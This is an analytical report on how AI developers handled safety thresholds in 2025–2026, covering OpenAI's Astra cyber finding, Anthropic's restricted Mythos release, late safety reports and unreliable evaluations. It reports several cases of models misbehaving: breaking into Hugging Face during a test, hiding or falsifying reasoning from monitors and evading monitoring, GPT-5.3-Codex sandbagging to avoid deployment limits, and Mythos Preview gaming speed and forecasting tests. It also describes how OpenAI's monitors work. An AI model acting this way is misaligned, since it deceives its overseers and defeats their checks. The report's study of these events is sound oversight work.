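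Developers added most of the new safeguards because they were unsure whether a model had reached a threshold. Astra is the only model in the table whose developer said it had definitely reached a threshold for serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) noted in a November update to the *International AI Safety Report* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened safeguards because they could not rule out that their new models might help someone create a biological weapon.

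GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI's coding model, is the best evidence that test results themselves can affect a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, one for each skill that past severe cyberattacks had needed: finding usable flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently. A model must pass all three before OpenAI considers it High, but passing them doesn't prove that it is.

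The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, had not been consistent enough, so OpenAI did not treat it as High. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three tests and got the extra safeguards. The two models were otherwise close, with matching results on professional hacking puzzles. On a test of attacks on real web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87 percent. OpenAI might have strengthened its cyber safeguards around that time anyway, but its different treatment of two such similar models suggests that the preset pass marks had some effect on its decision.

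OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra also lists changes inside the company, including stricter isolation of the model during development and an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. OpenAI also began monitoring every outside use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant computing power. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model to the public, even though Astra had reached the highest threshold in the company's framework.

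### The model Anthropic kept from the public

The largest known change to a release is Anthropic's decision not to release Mythos Preview generally, which its framework did not require. In tests, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview gives these abilities as the main reason for the decision, but states in a footnote that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, so these abilities could not have triggered one.

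Anthropic still based the restricted release on a threat model, reasoning that the ability to find software flaws would help attackers as well as defenders and that defenders should have it first. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on the condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. Anthropic had also delayed wide internal use for a 24-hour safety review because of early signs of the model's strength, which it had never done before. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic announced the restricted release on 7 April.

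The general public waited nine more weeks for a model of this class. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity and biology and hand them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 in cybersecurity. This arrangement let Anthropic sell most of the new model's abilities while holding back those it considered dangerous.

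Anthropic kept Mythos itself restricted but gradually gave more users access. It added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries before Mythos 5 came out, according to its page on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, and later set up programmes through which security teams and life scientists can apply. The US government temporarily interrupted access to Mythos 5 through export controls, which were unrelated to Anthropic's thresholds.

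A company may also restrict a release for commercial reasons, such as lacking the computing power to serve everyone. Outsiders can't tell how much such reasons influenced Anthropic's decision. But Anthropic gave up nine weeks of general sales of its best model while competitors were releasing theirs, so this case is the strongest evidence in the table of a costly decision.

The biology finding on Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic concluded that the model was below its threshold for novel weapons, but that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors." In April, Anthropic had admitted that on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such attackers "significant help". It said it would probably revise the wording, and did so in May. Under the old wording, Mythos 5 might have reached the threshold. Anthropic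 added stronger biology safeguards to Fable 5 anyway, so the revision affected the official record more than the product.

### Why some of the changes may not count

A safeguard released with a new model may have little to do with the threshold finding. Fable 5 also came with classifiers to stop it from helping people develop frontier AI models. Anthropic traced these to a concern in its February 2026 Risk Report that the company might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards. Here a risk analysis led directly to a change in a product. But Anthropic's terms already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, so the classifiers also protected its business, which made the analysis easy to act on.

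Companies can also loosen a safeguard after launch, when it gets less attention. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 7 August, two months after launch, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 percent. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, and it continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology. If most of the blocked requests were harmless, the change was sensible and reduced safety only slightly. Still, a record of the safeguards added at launch may not describe the product a few months later.

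An added safeguard also doesn't show that a company would have stopped the release if the safeguard hadn't been ready. Anthropic had prepared its ASL-3 safeguards in advance, and OpenAI had High safeguards for biology before it needed similar ones for cyber. The hard test would be a model that reached a threshold when the company had no safeguards ready and a competitor was about to release a model. No case in the table is publicly known to have met both conditions.

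Companies made almost all of these findings themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 concludes that the model was far from replacing the company's researchers, and cites external tests consistent with that conclusion. METR (2026) ran such tests over 10 business days, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

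Critics sometimes dispute a finding that led to no change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the November models had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, though he doubted that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump. He was much harsher about automated AI research, and headed that part of his review "We Are Being Gaslit Here". If he is right, Anthropic reached a threshold and did not acknowledge it in one of the cases that the table lists as "no change".

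Anthropic has also raised its estimate of a risk without any visible effect on releases. In June 2026 it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as very low. By August it had raised the rating to low, and in September it released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A low risk may well be acceptable, and the policy didn't require Anthropic to stop a release at that rating, but it also doesn't specify which rating would.

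### Safety reports that came late

A promise to publish a safety report is separate from a promise to add a safeguard, and much easier to check. In 2023, companies including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily committed to the White House that they would report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests. A report published weeks after a launch can't help customers or governments decide whether the launch was wise.

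Four lapses stand out in 2025:

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google opened the model to the public in late March and published its first safety report, a short model card, about three weeks later. It described the early version as experimental. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments.
- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI released the model in April without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.
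- **xAI's safety framework.** xAI published a draft in February and promised a finished version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework in August.
- **Grok 4.** xAI released the model in July and published its model card in August.

Google's and OpenAI's explanations both depend on what counts as a new frontier release. Google's is weaker, because the public could use the experimental model just as it could a finished one. xAI's case is simpler, because it had set its own deadline.

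Anthropic and OpenAI have since been more punctual in reporting on their major models. Anthropic published system cards on the launch days of Mythos Preview, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex and Astra. Timeliness is only part of what they promised, though. Within two days of Fable 5's launch, Anthropic changed how one of its new safeguards worked and had to revise the system card. Two weeks later it corrected the card's summary, which had given the wrong rating for the risk of misalignment. Even an accurate report, if published on launch day, comes too late for anyone outside the company to influence the release.

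### How companies kept their promises before 2025

The longest systematic record of company promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 companies on the eight commitments they had made from 2023 onwards. It divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company hired outsiders to attack its models or had a programme to detect insider threats. A company got one point for an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had done what it promised, and zero otherwise. The scores use information available by 31 December 2024, which is before the first case in the table.

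The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent, although Apple signed only in July 2024, a year after the first companies. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which was scored on three indicators per company. The average score was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

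These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a zero means that the public had no evidence. Wang and colleagues point out that the company could still have kept its promise. Keeping a promise without publishing evidence is especially likely for security, because a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies also mostly don't develop their own models, so a promise to protect weights made little sense for them. The true record on security was therefore probably better than 17 percent.

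The opposite error is also possible, because a company could score a point for something it had done for years before it signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report whether a commitment changed what they would otherwise have done. Hardly any companies have published this information. One exception is Anthropic's account of the decision it made after Sonnet 3.7.

Later scorecards measure slightly different things. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven companies in its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025 and gave none a grade above C+. It found that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported substantial testing for abilities that could lead to large-scale harm, such as bioterrorism. Every finding in the table comes from these three companies. A company that doesn't test for dangerous abilities will never have to report that a model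 has reached a threshold, so its record can look better than the record of a company that tests for them.

### Models the public never sees

The count depends mostly on system cards, which companies usually publish when they release a model. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic published a system card without a general release. Before April 2026, Anthropic could have withheld a dangerous model without any public record of it. The 2025 rows show no withheld models, but that is weak evidence that there were none.

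*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said that by late 2026 both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely. They also said that some of the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them.

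Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. They also debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

The sources were anonymous, and an employee's fear does not show that a model reached a threshold. Mills does not say which models were involved, whether any had reached a threshold, or whether the companies had decided to withhold them or just hadn't finished them. But the companies' replies support part of the story. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to allow for more security.

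That delay would be the only one in the count that the company itself attributed to safety. It can't go in the table because Anthropic did not name the model or say whether a threshold was the reason. The public count probably understates how often worries about risk have slowed development, and it may also miss cases where executives went ahead after staff raised such worries.

Anthropic has started to disclose a little more about unreleased models. Its August 2026 Risk Report explains how it covers them and discusses one called "Model 2". Outsiders could eventually learn about a dangerous model from such reports without waiting for its release.

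A company that keeps a model internal also gives up less than one that abandons it. It loses the sales but can still use the model for research, including research on the next model. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other problems. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

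## What happened when a model reached OpenAI's highest cyber threshold?

OpenAI slowed but did not stop work on Astra, and released it 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company's framework called for halting development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards in those weeks but did not publish a separate Critical standard before the release.

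| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| July | Restricted research after its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models meant for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
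| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

### From the first warning to the release

OpenAI reached its first conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of tests and advice from experts, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company began moving Astra into isolated test environments, with limited access to networks and tools and stronger encryption of the model's weights. Any Astra work that didn't yet meet the new controls had to stop, while the rest continued.

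By 18 August the slowdown had widened. OpenAI had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while staff attacked the company's own research systems to find weaknesses. A "significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems, and safety research had priority. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

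OpenAI resumed that run four days before it formally designated Astra as Critical, though it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company says the large runs it held back were for training future versions of Astra, so the hold probably had little effect on the model it released to the public in September.

OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its protections. In Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official had already mentioned plans for a delay. Astra therefore counts as both a delayed release and one with added safeguards, although a count based on launch-day announcements would miss the delay. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the delay lasted, because the company had not published a release date.

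### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI's halt rule, read strictly, required all development of Astra to stop until a Critical standard existed, but some training and testing continued through August.

The wording gives OpenAI some leeway. The halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until September the company said only that it could not rule this out. The rule also requires only that a standard be "specified", which an internal document could do. On 18 August OpenAI reported that it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements, and it allowed Astra work to continue only where that work met the strictest of them. If those requirements were the standard, pausing the work that fell short of them comes close to what the framework requires.

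But outsiders can't check whether they were. The nearest thing to a public standard is in the 1 September announcement, which says that safeguards for Critical models must "robustly prevent" attackers from using Astra to build exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. These are sensible goals, but OpenAI didn't state how much evidence would show that it had met them. The framework refers readers to an appendix of example safeguards and tests for High models, but its entries for Critical models have no such reference.

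OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises an internal report on the safeguards. The company's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI kept the full report private partly because some details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold how the classifiers work, but a weaker one for withholding the standard the safeguards had to meet, such as how many hours of expert attack they had to survive.

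OpenAI also confirmed the Critical finding and declared the safeguards sufficient in the same announcement. Astra was therefore never officially both Critical and inadequately protected, so the halt rule never visibly applied to it. OpenAI promised a revised framework on 18 August but gave no date for it, and launched Astra two weeks later under the old one.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes her view that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety bars, and that no fixed delay is right for every model. By that standard, whether 27 days is enough depends on a safety bar that OpenAI has not published.

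### What the slowdown cost

Monitoring is the only ongoing overhead that OpenAI quantified. It estimated this at roughly 20 percent of the monitored inference compute, which is the computing power used to run the models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) overstates this as "a fifth of the machine", because the figure excludes the computing power that updates a model's weights during training and any work that OpenAI doesn't monitor. The figure also varies a lot between kinds of work.

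Detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token, a small unit of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that an alert is false, and they are expected to pause the work if they can't. But OpenAI's own tests found that Astra could sometimes evade monitoring when testers told it to.

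OpenAI also wrote that securing its research systems had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no sum. According to the system card, one measured part of the automated search for jailbreaks took about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-equivalent chips. A thousand such chips would finish that in a little over eight days. That is a modest expense for a company of OpenAI's size, and the lost weeks of training probably cost it much more.

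OpenAI warned that the new checks would sometimes interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Someone using ChatGPT may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but if a business has built Astra into its own software, the task stops.

### What Astra could do at launch

At launch, Astra could review code for security flaws but would not create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Fuller access comes through Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted security professionals. OpenAI measured how many tasks each version of Astra completed and ran the same tests on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

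| Task | Sol, standard | Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, standard | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulated attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

The standard version of Astra does very little of this work, but the same was true of Sol, which OpenAI rated only High. On these two measures, the Critical finding barely changed what ordinary users could get. It affected vetted users more. OpenAI first gave Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to Daybreak Blue later.

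OpenAI also made Astra harder to trick. In a test of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. The comparison favors Astra, because OpenAI built the test from attacks designed to beat its earlier models. Still, half of the attacks came from a system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, and four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

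### Had an earlier model already reached Critical?

Two weeks before the August announcement, several critics argued that OpenAI had already reached the Critical threshold. Two OpenAI models, Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had taken part in the Hugging Face breach. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical definition. Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project thought a plain reading supported this. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the breach didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

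A model counts as Critical if it can build exploits "of all severity levels" for unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or if it can devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking well-defended targets given only a general goal.

Johnson conceded that "all severity levels" was open to dispute. The phrase might require a model to produce even the most serious exploits, such as those that take control of an operating system's kernel, the core program that manages everything else on the computer. It was unclear in July whether the exploits used in the breach were that severe. The critics have a better case under the other half of the definition, which doesn't mention severity. That case depends on whether Hugging Face was a well-defended target and whether the attack was new.

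OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report after a review. On 7 August the company wrote that it had assessed previous models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High, but it did not name the unreleased one. It later called Astra, which was not involved in the breach, the first model it was designating as Critical. That implies the unreleased model was rated lower, but OpenAI gave no test results to support such a rating.

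A rating of High looks right for Sol. The security company Irregular tested both models on 226 problems involving real software and hardware. Sol solved 34, and Astra solved 86. In OpenAI's test of breaking out of restricted environments, Sol succeeded against one of 22 targets and Astra against ten.

The unreleased model is harder to judge, and OpenAI's later assessment of Astra supports the critics. OpenAI's experts set Astra to attack a browser and an operating system without hints. After 29 hours it broke a version of the browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and after another 12 hours it broke the official release. It took control of the operating system within 12 hours. These results are impressive, but they cover two products, and the definition requires "many". Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. So OpenAI seems to have read its definition cautiously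 in September and called Astra Critical without waiting for proof on every point. The same reading might have led it to call the unreleased model Critical in July.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said the company wasn't monitoring the escaped model because it had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin reported. This makes any rating from before the breach less convincing. The unreleased model was plausibly already Critical, but the public evidence doesn't establish that. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the model's scores on the tests it gave Astra.

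OpenAI had faced a similar argument in February, when critics said it had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyber. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The framework mentions that ability in its description of the risk but doesn't make it a condition in its list of required safeguards, so the critics' reading was more natural.

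### Why OpenAI slowed down

The breach is the best explanation for the two-week pause in training. OpenAI says it paused after the breach to harden its training systems. Right after the breach, it had also stopped its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers. Earlier in the week of the Astra announcement, OpenAI engineer Michael Dalton told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Staff were testing Astra that week and may have seen early results, but work on the security problems was already under way.

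OpenAI disputes part of this, stressing in Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The record supports that for the measures aimed at Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI extended its monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools, citing the possible Critical rating. It imposed its strictest security rules on Astra for the same reason, and told the government that it planned to delay the release.

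The hold on the largest run probably had more than one cause. OpenAI wanted a more secure training environment, which suggests the breach was one cause, but it also wanted better evidence of alignment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a newsletter writer that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", which would be a reason to wait even if no model had come near a cyber threshold.

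OpenAI also faced outside pressure. It was preparing for an expected stock market listing, and the Trump administration was working out how to review new models before release. Members of Congress were pushing an "AI Kill Switch" bill (Rep. Lieu's office, *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026). Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause.

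Anthropic faced much of the same pressure. It was also expecting a stock market listing, faced the same government review, and had models that gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Yet days before OpenAI's August report, Anthropic said it had no need to pause if it followed its planned safeguards. So outside pressure alone doesn't explain what OpenAI did. The companies may have acted differently because Anthropic has no cyber threshold, but Anthropic's incidents were also milder. Its models had internet access because of a mistake, whereas OpenAI's broke out.

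The threshold also gave outsiders something specific to press OpenAI about. In July, Calvin could quote the Critical rule and ask whether the company would have adequate safeguards before it continued. Thirteen days later, OpenAI applied the same rule to Astra.

Most likely, the breach led OpenAI to stop training in general, and the threshold finding then led it to keep Astra under tighter restrictions and delay its release. It is much less certain what OpenAI would have done about Astra without the breach. It would have reached the same finding in August, but without knowing about the weaknesses in its research systems, and it might well have judged those systems secure enough to continue.

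## Why do tests often fail to settle whether a threshold has been reached?

Tests often fail to settle whether a threshold has been reached because showing that a model is safe takes different evidence from showing that it is dangerous. A model that designs a working weapon is dangerous, but if it doesn't design one, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask.

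Passing an easy test doesn't show that a model is dangerous. Plenty of biology students can answer textbook questions about viruses but couldn't make a biological weapon, so a model that answers them correctly may also be harmless. Failing is more informative, because anyone able to make such a weapon could answer these questions, and a model that can't probably wouldn't help an attacker much. Companies therefore learn most when a model fails an easy test or passes a hard one. Recent models have often passed the easy tests, which doesn't settle whether they could help an attacker.

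### Why quick tests stopped being reassuring

OpenAI's framework separates "scalable evaluations", which are automated and quick enough to run before every release, from "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and testing by outside experts. OpenAI sets a cutoff score for each quick test in advance. If a model scores below the cutoffs, the Safety Advisory Group can conclude without further testing that the model hasn't reached the threshold. If the model scores above them, the group can declare the threshold reached or ask for a deep dive.

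Quick tests were reassuring as long as models failed them. Anthropic wrote that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore no longer make a strong case that the risk from a given model was low, but the passing results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity" and gave it as one reason for rewriting its policy that month.

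Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, was in that zone. According to the system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), the model reached the pass mark on every test for known weapons except one, which involved evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Anthropic's automated tests for the next threshold had become too easy to show that a model fell short of it. In a trial of creative biology, people using the model did about twice as well as people without it, but the experts who graded their plans didn't broadly agree that any single one was likely to succeed. The trial could therefore be read as showing either substantial help or very little.

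Different tests can also support different conclusions. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.3-Codex on virology experiments that had gone wrong, the model beat the median expert, who scored 22 percent. On questions about errors in published laboratory protocols, it scored below the median expert's 42 percent. OpenAI still treated the model as High for biology.

A score depends on the testers' methods as well as on the model. In one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, a model tries to make a piece of code run faster on AI chips. Anthropic had equated a 300-fold speedup with 40 hours of an expert's work. Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. With the standard setup it reached only 190-fold, according to *Section 2*, a set of published notes on a later system card. Testers who had tried only the standard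 setup would have recorded that the model fell short of the 300-fold mark. OpenAI's framework treats any one-time test of a model as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do.

Models can also distort the results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model wrote in its reasoning about "optimizing for survival" by avoiding limits on its deployment. Claude Mythos Preview instead inflated its scores. In one speed test, it moved all the computation outside the timed section, and in a forecasting test, it found the answers and trained on them. Anthropic was able to discard those runs only because it had noticed them.

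### What 153 novices did in a laboratory

A more realistic test puts people in a laboratory. Anthropic says it supported an extensive trial of this kind and also found the results ambiguous. The largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They were randomly assigned to two groups. One group could use the internet with all AI tools blocked, and the other could use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety classifiers.

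Everyone then worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus (a harmless one that carries a fluorescent protein). Participants were told the goal of each task but not how to reach it, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

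| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row reports the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had named in advance, and shows no significant difference. The result is very uncertain because only nine people finished. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from AI users being about a quarter as likely to succeed to being 2.6 times as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group would finish. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

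Other parts of the data show signs of a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and it finished the cell task about six days sooner. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. Still, the upper end of the range makes a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. Anthropic's mark for Opus 4 was above that range, at 2.8 times, though it applied to written plans.

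The trial is weaker evidence about later models. It ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had been released. Anthropic describes this as a general problem with laboratory trials, because more powerful models are released before the results are available.

How far the finding applies to better models depends on why people failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, probably because a video shows how to handle cells better than text does. A model that knows more biology wouldn't necessarily overcome that limit of text. But in the DNA task, the models often gave people the wrong sequences and reagents. Better models could make fewer of these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues note that specialised biology systems released since the trial already do.

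A determined attacker might also use the models better than the participants, who had four hours of training in using AI. In the AI group, 40 percent never uploaded an image to a model. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial also made some things easier than they would be for an attacker, by supplying a fully equipped laboratory and letting people practise the steps separately. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

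The trial may be most useful for interpreting quick tests. Models that outscored experts on written virology questions didn't noticeably help beginners finish the work in the trial, so a high score on those questions is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Someone would have to repeat the trial with newer models to find out whether that is still true.

### When an uncertain test is worth running

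A company can act without being certain of danger. It needs to know only whether danger is likely enough to justify a particular precaution, and a weak test is sometimes enough to show that.

In an invented example, a company thinks there is a 0.30 chance that its new model is dangerous. Its quick test flags 95 percent of dangerous models but also 80 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous, and the test would flag 285 of them along with 560 of the 700 safe ones. A flagged model therefore has a 285 in 845 chance of being dangerous, or 0.34, which is barely higher than before the test. Only 155 models would go unflagged, and 15 of those would be dangerous, so an unflagged model's chance of being dangerous falls to 0.10.

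Suppose a dangerous model would cause 20 units of harm, and each precaution would prevent all of it. A precaution is worth taking if its cost, in the same units, is less than 20 times the chance that the model is dangerous.

| Precaution | Cost | Worth it above | After a flag (0.34) | After no flag (0.10) | Value of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra safeguard | 1 | 0.05 | Add it | Add it | 0 |
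| Short pause | 5 | 0.25 | Pause | Don't pause | 0.475 |
| Long pause | 8 | 0.40 | Don't pause | Don't pause | 0 |

The test can change only the decision about the short pause. The safeguard is worth adding whatever the result because its burden is so small, and even a flagged model isn't likely enough to be dangerous to justify the long pause. Without the test, the company would take the short pause every time, since the 0.30 probability that the model is dangerous is above the 0.25 threshold. With the test, it skips the pause in the 15.5 percent of cases where the model isn't flagged. That saves 0.775 on average and adds 0.30 in expected harm, for a net gain of 0.475.

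This is one explanation for the record of threshold findings. If safeguards are a small burden compared with the harm, a company should add them without waiting for proof, as Anthropic and OpenAI have often done. The same evidence may be far too weak to justify a long delay. If the invented test were better and flagged only 20 percent of safe models, the chance that a model is dangerous would be 0.67 after a flag and 0.03 without one, and all three decisions would depend on the result.

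The example leaves out who bears the harm. Most victims of a biological attack would have no connection to the company. If the company counted only 4 of the 20 as its own loss, neither pause would be worthwhile for it even if the model were certainly dangerous, and better testing would not change that.

### Asking staff whether a model could replace them

Anthropic's automated tests of AI research also stopped being informative with Opus 4.6, which passed most of them. The company's policy at the time had a threshold for models that could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works only remotely. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to decide whether Opus 4.6 had reached that threshold.

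Eleven of the 16 thought the model was unlikely to replace such a researcher in their field, even after three months of improving the tools around it. Three thought it likely with those improvements, and two thought it possible already. Anthropic then contacted the five who gave higher answers, partly because some had also given answers that seemed inconsistent, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. It concluded that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

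METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identifies several problems with Anthropic's staff survey. One of the five people Anthropic followed up with never directly answered the question, so the statement about "none of the 16" was inaccurate, and METR expected Anthropic to correct it. The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help decide whether the model had reached the threshold, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "we don't expect to see". Following up only with people who gave worrying answers could also bias the result in one direction, and Mowshowitz suspected that it had. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

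The most serious problem is that the lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. The invented company above would take a short pause at a 30 percent chance and skip it at 10 percent, but both would count as "unlikely" in a survey like this. Mowshowitz argues that even a 10 percent chance should count as reaching the threshold, because Anthropic was supposed to rule the ability out. He still thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 with ASL-3 safeguards.

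Employees may also be poor judges of whether a threshold has been reached. The staff surveyed estimated that the model had raised their productivity by anywhere from 30 to 700 percent. Some of that spread probably reflects differences between their jobs, but METR was already sceptical of such estimates because of its earlier research on software developers. METR also objected to the threshold itself, because research could speed up enormously without being fully automated if models did all the engineering and ran all the experiments while people only chose the direction.

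METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It based this largely on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. That is good evidence, but the public use came too late to help Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

Anthropic relied even less on tests for Mythos Preview in April. The model beat the best human performance on every automated research task. In a new survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a reader's summary. Anthropic's system card concludes that the model was below the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model". Anthropic reached this conclusion mainly because staff had used the model extensively in their daily work and it didn't seem close to replacing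 them, especially the senior ones. It conceded that the basis for this judgment was hard to show to outsiders.

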